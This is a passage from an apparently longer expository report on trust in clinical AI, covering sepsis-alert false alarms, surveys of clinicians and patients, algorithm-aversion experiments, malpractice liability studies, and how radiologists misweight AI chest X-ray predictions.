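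Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the sepsis model during the first wave of COVID-19, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 patient with the third week after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, though the researchers did not check. Even correct alerts are a burden when they arrive faster than staff can respond.

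Staff also distrust sepsis alerts that involve no AI. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed junior doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital about an alert based on fixed rules. Of the 80 who knew about it, 62 found it unhelpful and 50 complained of alert fatigue. Critics most often said that it fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis and for patients already being treated. Only 14% of the trainees invited replied, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to do so. But hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* also said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. Some distrust of AI in hospitals may come from experience with older software of this kind.

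### A better model that still raises many false alarms

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, including Emory. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one. That is a large improvement, but 74–87% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis.

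The burden looks heavier to someone answering individual alerts. Staff at the four systems would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar contrast for the second version, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions.

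Muting repeat alerts interrupts staff less, but it may also suppress correct warnings. The four-system study recommends muting, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

Part of the problem is that even a good model raises mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. If 30 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a model that catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients will raise 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones. About four out of five alerts will be false.

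Dutta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether staff are right to trust AI less for sicker patients. They ran the locally trained second version of a sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the model's AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Most ICU patients already have abnormal readings, so those readings do less to distinguish the patients who will develop sepsis. On this evidence, ICU doctors have good reason to trust the score less than ward doctors do.

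Even if a model has a lower AUC for very sick patients, its alerts about them may be more likely to be right, because sepsis is more common in that group. Among emergency patients, the AUC was 0.74 in the most urgent category and 0.95 in the "less urgent" one. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how often alerts are correct, was 0.34 for the most urgent patients and 0.04 for the less urgent.

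The Emory clinicians' trust in AI was as low in the emergency department, where this model did best, as in the ICU, so their distrust fits the model's performance better in the ICU. The comparison is only suggestive because they were answering about AI in general. Still, it shows why a sense that "this patient is too sick for AI" is a poor substitute for accuracy figures from each department.

Of the 57 respondents, 35 said they had never used AI in clinical practice. But Emory's hospitals had used alerts from Epic's sepsis model, first the old version and then the new one, before the survey began. Some of the 35 had probably received these alerts without thinking of the model as AI.

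Darla and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that hospitals introduce AI first for stable patients, where staff trust it most, and later extend it to sicker ones. Staff could then bring the trust they developed with stable patients into the ICU, where the same model may be less accurate, and rely on it too much. Hospitals would need to measure the model's accuracy again at each step.

Ignoring alerts altogether could also harm patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval, 9–29%). Hospitals that install an alert often retrain staff and tighten their procedures as well, so the alert may not account for all of the reduction. For the Epic model, Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that suggests better survival, and they consider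 it prone to bias. Still, even an unreliable alert could save lives if staff do the check it prompts and the check is quick.

How much distrust is reasonable also depends on which version a hospital uses. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### Wide use and reserve in larger surveys

Doctors now use AI much more than the Emory figures might suggest. The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Their most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care. More than three-quarters believed AI improves their ability to care for patients.

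Many had reservations all the same. Some 40% were equally excited and concerned, and 88% worried about doctors losing skills. Asked what would encourage wider adoption, 88% stressed thorough checks of safety and effectiveness. Among regulatory measures, clear liability rules ranked highest, which is understandable when a doctor may have to answer for following a wrong output or rejecting a right one. (The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in how those rules turn out.)

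A November 2026 survey by Gallup and West Health, a group of health care nonprofits, had similar results. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Among primary care doctors, 78% used it to look up medications and 53% to review test results or images, so its use isn't confined to paperwork. But doctors can still judge the answers they look up, and someone can draft notes with AI every day while doubting its sepsis alerts, so these figures don't imply that doctors would let AI settle a diagnosis.

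Patients make a similar distinction. In a parallel survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could override them, compared with 9% if no doctor reviewed them. For reading medical images, the shares were 53% with an override and 13% with no doctor involved.

The figures in Thompson's article don't support its headline that patients are more comfortable than doctors. The 36% figure is the share of doctors who thought most patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions. It doesn't measure the doctors' own comfort, so subtracting it from 56% to get a "20-point gap" mixes two different quantities. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) more accurately reports that patients are more open to such decisions than clinicians assume.

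Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, published in October 2026, breaks down public attitudes by task. In June, Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults from a nationally representative panel.

| Task | Open to AI alone | Open if a human does the final review | Not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
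| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

People were most opposed to AI deciding insurance claims, even though a diagnosis can matter more to a patient's health. They may suspect that an insurer would use AI to save money at their expense. If so, they distrust the insurer as much as the software.

Pew also found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. This seems to contradict Gallup's finding that 56% were comfortable, but the results most likely differ because Gallup told respondents that a doctor could override the AI.

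In a national poll of 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional, though only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. According to Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy.

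Patients who accept AI only if a doctor can overrule it rely on the doctor to notice its errors. But a doctor or nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts that week may no longer check new ones closely, and four out of five clinicians in the Gallup survey had no formal AI training to help them judge which outputs need checking.

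## Experiments on why people avoid algorithms when the consequences are serious

The Emory clinicians who trusted AI less for sicker patients may have had a good reason, since at least one sepsis model is less accurate in intensive care. An experiment can remove that reason by fixing the accuracy of the algorithm and the human expert and telling participants both figures. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 143 students at a German university. The students still chose the less accurate human more often when the consequences were serious than when they were not.

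Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring human judgement to an algorithm's, even when people know that the algorithm is at least as accurate. Psychologists have proposed several causes, some of which apply much better to patients than to doctors or loan officers.

### Six decisions with the same odds

Each student played a business owner who had to assign a service to either an algorithm or human experts. Each saw only one of six services: driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for meal boxes or forecasting the weather. The instructions always gave the algorithm's success rate as 70% and the experts' as 60%.

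Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. They determined this by drawing a card from a pack of ten, which held seven winning cards if they had picked the algorithm and six if they had picked the experts. The algorithm was therefore worth €2.80 on average and the experts €2.40 in every scenario. Students also rated the seriousness of their scenario from 0 to 10.

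| Service | Average gravity | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 19 of 25 (76%) |

Across the three most serious scenarios, 51% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% across the other three (p = 0.014). For each extra point of seriousness, the chance of choosing it was about 3.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval, 0.5–7.3). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think harder about important decisions and so choose the option with better odds.

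In every scenario, the experts failed in 40 of every hundred cases and the algorithm in 30, but the harm from those ten extra failures depends on the task. Ten bad weather forecasts leave some people without a coat, while ten misread MRI scans could include several missed tumours. Based on the students' choices, their average expected success rate was 67.1% in the trivial scenarios and 65.1% in the serious ones. Filiz and colleagues call this pattern of doing worse where success matters more "the tragedy of algorithm aversion".

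The word "tragedy" may be too strong for this experiment. Each student gave up only 40 cents on average by choosing the experts, and there was no real patient. With so little at stake, some may have chosen the experts to express a view about who ought to read scans. People can also want a doctor for reasons other than success rate, such as having someone who can answer questions and take responsibility. The team counts every choice of the experts as irrational, which assumes that students cared only about the bonus.

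The scenarios also differ in more than gravity. Weather forecasters have long relied on computers, but probably few of the students had ridden in a self-driving car by the time of the experiment in November 2020. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of splitting the six scenarios into two groups of three, and only the split by gravity gave a statistically significant difference. But with so few students per scenario, they could easily have missed other influences. The high gravity score for recipes is also odd, and suggests that some students were rating importance to the business rather than danger to people.

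### Changing only the stakes

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. All 150 students faced the same decision at a large company and could follow either a management consultant (successful 60% of the time) or a computer program (70%). Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a mistake could threaten its survival. Students in both groups earned €1 for a success.

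When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31%) when the company's survival was at stake. This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The team also reports a stronger result for the 99 business students, among whom the consultant's share rose from 12% to 36% (p = 0.008). Among the other 51 students, however, the share fell from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). The business students may have taken the scenario more seriously, or the contrast between the two groups may be due to chance.

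Earlier research is mixed. Filiz and colleagues' 2023 article cites a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how badly an algorithm's error hurt someone, for example by wrongly denying them a loan, and found no effect on aversion to algorithms. Participants had no clear evidence that the algorithm was the better option, and no money depended on their answers. The article also cites a survey in which people were less willing to use algorithms to diagnose diseases or judge creditworthiness than to check spelling or plan a route.

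Higher stakes probably make people more averse to algorithms, but the effect seems modest. Even when the company's survival was at stake, 69% of the students followed the program.

### Errors that people have seen

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) argues that people abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted business students' percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank, using the same eight facts about each applicant that the participants had.

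The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off each one was. Another saw the model's predictions and errors, a third saw both their own and the model's, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more rounds would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

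People who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more (an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions). On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group with no practice and 2.49 in the group that saw only the model. People who had seen their own errors were only slightly less confident in themselves than those who had not (2.47, compared with 2.70), and the difference could be due to chance.

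The pattern held when the model's advantage in accuracy was much larger. In two experiments on predicting airline passenger numbers, people's average error was nearly twice the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made participants less likely to bet on it. The pattern also held when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

People had reason to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but less than one in five of its predictions fell within five percentiles of the truth. Only about one in seven of people's own predictions were that close, yet they lost less confidence in themselves.

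This explanation fits hospital staff well. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts sees the model's false alarms all day but gets no comparable count of the cases that nurses and doctors miss. It fits lending less well, because a loan officer never learns about good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejected. It also can't explain why how serious the consequences were affected students' choices in the two German experiments, because none of the students saw the algorithm make a prediction before choosing.

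People can also lose trust in human experts who make mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in which the technician either succeeded at once or made a mistake and corrected it. The mistake lowered trust in the technician even though the scan ended well. When the researchers added data from 157 people in a similar experiment on academic advice, they found no reliable difference between the two settings in how much an error lowered trust in the human expert. The AI system in these experiments was always right, so the results don't show whether the same mistake would have lowered trust in it more.

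### The chance of being exactly right

People may accept larger errors on average for a better chance of a perfect answer. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, tested this idea in nine studies with 4,820 people. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 feels worse than going from off by 10 to off by 12.

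Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a human's are perfect half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm has the lower average error, 4 compared with 5. But if a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, their average displeasure is √4 = 2 with the algorithm and ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.6 with the human, so they will prefer the human. Developers often build models to minimise squared error, which penalises large misses heavily and averages 16 for the algorithm and 50 for the human.

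In some of the experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable the outcome was and asked people to choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the outcome became less predictable. As that chance fell, people became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*

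Chicago Booth's *Why We Prefer Human Judgment to Algorithms* describes a related study in which people expected an algorithm to beat them but rejected it after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. Dietvorst's *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025) reports 16 more studies in which people cared more about being right than about limiting the size of their errors.

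This may help explain why the Emory staff had as little trust in AI for undiagnosed emergency patients as for critically ill ones, since both are hard to predict. However, the idea fits forecasts that can be nearly right, such as how long a patient will live, better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a borrower will default. The advice in the German experiments also either succeeded or failed, so a wish for perfection can't explain why more students chose the human when the stakes rose. Dietvorst's 2025 studies also concern laypeople, and trained staff may have learned to fear large errors more.

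### Being treated as an average case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered university students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of the students, 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers gave the same accuracy for both. Further experiments linked this reluctance to a belief that machines overlook what is particular to each patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI care as personalised, or when a doctor kept the final decision.

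The worry has some basis, because a model can't account for facts its developers left out. In the stress test, though, the computer was just as accurate as the doctor, so whatever it overlooked did not make it worse overall. Clinicians and loan officers have better reason to worry when they know something about a person that is missing from the data, because the system's average accuracy is then a poor guide to that case.

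The worry about being treated as average doesn't explain the results of the 2023 experiment very well. Finding someone a partner depends on personal details as much as reading a scan does, yet 75% of the students were willing to let the algorithm do it.

### Moral objections to machines

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants read about choices that could harm someone and judged whether a machine or a human should make them. They preferred the human, even when the machine's decision turned out well. The researchers attribute this aversion partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce the aversion, but they found it hard to eliminate.

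This fits the 2023 results better than the follow-up. The three most serious scenarios in 2023 all involved someone's life or freedom, while the danger in the follow-up was to a company, although its employees would presumably have suffered too.

Bigman and Gray's explanation probably applies more to the public than to medical staff, who usually receive AI outputs only as advice. Patients and borrowers may face fully automated decisions, and they object to the lack of a human. In the Gallup survey, far fewer patients were comfortable with AI-driven treatment decisions if no doctor reviewed them.

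### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Professionals also have to answer for their decisions, unlike students in a laboratory. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey it also cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% expected the radiologist and the manufacturer to share responsibility. Doctors who expect to be blamed for an AI system's mistakes have a reason to avoid using it.

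Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's finding is the bigger legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

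Participants acting as jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how many of the AI's "normal" results were mistaken. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

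Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI output also affects how jurors judge the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 75% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI output visible, and 53% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

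The missed bleed and the harm to the patient were identical, so jurors presumably saw the separate first reading as a sign of care. The second figure is close to the 56% for a case without AI, although the two figures come from different groups of participants.

A second reading takes time, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* notes that practices would have to weigh that time against the efficiency they hope to gain from AI. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses an abnormality.

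In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because judges in some countries rely on medical experts rather than juries. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose had harmed her. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

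| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For each dose, every group's average was higher when the AI had recommended that dose. Among US adults, the gain was 0.42 points for either dose. In Germany, however, the gain was statistically clear only for the nonstandard dose among physicians and only for the standard dose among other adults.

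On this evidence, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow an AI output even while doubting it. That would produce over-reliance. For example, a radiologist might send a healthy person for a CT scan because overruling the software felt too risky. Fear of blame better explains why doctors might not want AI in the first place. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the image, and that a patient's lawyer could use them later.

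Doctors' expectations may not match how jurors behave. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an older study in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person, so doctors' fear of being blamed for using one has some basis. But there is little direct evidence on how this fear affects clinical decisions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. These results may not carry over to lending, since a loan officer usually answers to a manager rather than a jury.

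### Experiments in which people prefer the algorithm

Many people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to estimate a quantity, such as a man's weight from his photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise the estimate. Participants moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The researchers found similar results for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction.

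These findings and algorithm aversion conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 article as evidence of how people treat algorithms in general, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. In that article's first experiment, participants who had no practice were more confident in the model (3.04) than in themselves (2.70). Most students in both German experiments also chose the algorithm. People seem fairly willing to accept an algorithm's advice on a question with a measurable answer, but less willing after seeing its mistakes or when a decision could do serious harm.

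Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own rather than another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that, across their experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. This is relevant to radiologists and loan officers, who must weigh the software's judgement against their own.

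Studies with language models have also had mixed results. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People who believed AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, even when the label said a doctor had worked with the AI. This is hard to reconcile with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people stop resisting medical AI when a doctor makes the final decision.

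Yet most of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. A chatbot can give reasons for its answer, which the statistical model in Dietvorst's experiments could not, and this may offset some of the trust lost when people see it make errors. Reis and colleagues measured what people said they would do, while Jones and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers. Self-reports are more common in medicine, where 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust in Strong and colleagues' review relied mainly on them.

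Job experience seems to increase aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues repeated their test with national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. These professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

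## Radiologists who discount correct AI predictions

Like the national security professionals Logg and colleagues tested, radiologists seem to give algorithmic advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed 227 radiologists the predictions of an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

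The researchers attribute this result to how radiologists combined the AI output with their own reading of the X-ray. Low trust of the kind that surveys measure doesn't explain it. In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice.

### Four sets of information

Radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. They saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system used. For each possible finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

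The AI system, CheXpert, came from academic research and was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It produced a list of probabilities and did not mark the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two groups show how AI changed the same person's opinion of the same X-ray.

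Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy by how closely each answer matched the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital.

### No average gain in accuracy

The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (hazy or white areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs. The AI had an AUC of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' estimates reached 0.88, so even an ideal combination of the two would have been only slightly better than the AI alone.

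When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were about 18% closer to them. But their average error, the distance between their estimate and the panel's verdict, was 0.226 without AI and about 0.003 higher with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading took about 4% longer with AI, or roughly six seconds per patient.

The clinical history reduced the average error by 4%. It contained useful information that the AI lacked, which supports the common complaint that AI overlooks facts about the patient.

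Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. AI predictions helped when they put the chance of disease close to zero or when radiologists had been unsure. They did harm when the prediction was uncertain or when radiologists had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the disease.

### Two errors in combining evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a radiologist's opinion with an AI output. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The AI gives an output that is six times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. If the AI output is independent of the radiologist's evidence, the odds rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5,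 which is a 60% chance of disease.

A radiologist who gives the AI only half the weight it deserves multiplies the odds by the square root of 6 instead of by 6. The odds rise to 0.61, a 38% chance of disease. If the radiologist treats patients whenever disease is more likely than not, the discount leaves this patient untreated.

However, the radiologist and the AI system both work from the same X-ray, so the AI output partly repeats what the radiologist has already taken into account. If the correct likelihood ratio after allowing for this overlap is only 2, the odds should rise to 0.5, or a 33% chance. A radiologist who went to 60% would be counting the shared evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

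Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists make both errors. In the model that best fits their data, radiologists treat the AI output as independent evidence but give it a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own opinion. (Half weight in the example above is 0.5.) With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at 32%. That is far too low if the AI evidence is independent, but almost exactly right if the correct ratio is 2, because the two errors cancel out.

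They don't always cancel, because overlap can also reverse the direction in which an AI prediction should move a radiologist's estimate. The panel judged about 15% of the findings in the main analysis to be present, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease. But suppose a radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch and put the chance at 60%. An AI system that analysed the same patch would usually give a high figure too, so a prediction of only 30% should make the radiologist less confident. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence becomes more confident instead. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although they should have lowered them to make the best use of the evidence.

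The team sorted the readings by how the AI output should have changed the radiologist's opinion, compared with how it would have changed it if the evidence were independent:

| Correct change of opinion | Share of readings | Effect of AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Same direction, but smaller | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Opposite direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

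A radiologist whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would change opinion in the right direction but not far enough, and would still do at least as well as without AI. The losses in the last two rows come from double counting, and giving the AI too little weight reduces them.

The team inferred this explanation from the radiologists' estimates. Nobody asked the radiologists how they had reasoned, and the team did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The team did test one alternative explanation, that fear of a lawsuit might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate after seeing an AI output but not to lower it. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and AI helped them most in these cases.

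### When low trust protects accuracy

Persuading people to trust AI more could make them less accurate if they count the evidence they share with it twice. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when this would happen. Their model includes how informative the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each are (capability), the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has (overlap), and the weight the person gives to the AI, where 1 is full weight (trust).

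For a person who completely ignores the overlap, the AI lowers accuracy if its capability, as a fraction of the person's own, is below

(trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust.

At 90% overlap, this threshold is 0.8 at full trust and 0.6 at half trust. An AI with 70% of the person's capability would therefore harm someone who trusted it fully and slightly help someone who trusted it half as much. A more capable AI can do more harm than a very weak one because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

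The harm is small, though. In this example, the formula implies that a fully trusting person who is right 76% of the time without the AI would still be right about 75% of the time with it in the worst case. The AI can also do harm on average only if it is less capable than the person, and it was at least as capable as most radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Low trust does more harm as AI improves. With an overlap of 50%, the AI alone outperforms the person and AI together once it is 1.62 times as capable as the person, provided the person trusts it fully. If the person gives it only half weight, that threshold falls to 1.41 times.

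Kong and colleagues tested the model on online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots. The workers gave the AI a weight of about 0.29, close to the radiologists' 0.26, though the tasks were very different. Even so, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. The overlap was low (7% for one chatbot and 13% for the other), so there was little evidence to count twice. The data also showed that workers did not completely ignore the overlap.

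Workers paired with the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the chatbot alone. When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it in 92% of disagreements raised accuracy to 87.7%. For the weaker chatbot, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because it didn't take into account the chatbot's reasoning, which workers could read. The case for raising trust therefore depends on how good the AI is, and both chatbots are far behind current ones.

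### Dividing cases between AI and radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that hospitals could avoid these errors by having either the AI or a radiologist decide each case. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had seen its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they did better without its prediction than with it.

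To find the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, the team set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a disease. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, though real ones can cost far more. When the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI output. Compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist, this arrangement would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 of the $10 in radiologist time per patient.

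This calculation uses the radiologists' actual results, so it doesn't rely on the theory about why they went wrong, but it assumes they will keep using AI in the same way. If they combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI output in most cases whenever a missed diagnosis has serious consequences. Training might be an alternative to dividing the cases, but the experiment did not test any training.

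In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used data from the same radiologists to develop a more flexible method. For each case, it chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. If a radiologist's time becomes more expensive, the method can adjust without retraining. It performed as well as or better than the methods they compared it with.

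A hospital would face several difficulties in dividing cases this way. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If the AI is confident that the lungs are clear but unsure about the heart, a radiologist must still open the image, so little time is saved. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases may also start to read differently. The UK bans AI as the sole reader of an X-ray, so hospitals there could not divide cases this way at all. A Swedish trial of breast screening tried a more cautious division, in which AI decided only how many radiologists read each mammogram.

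### Which radiologists benefit

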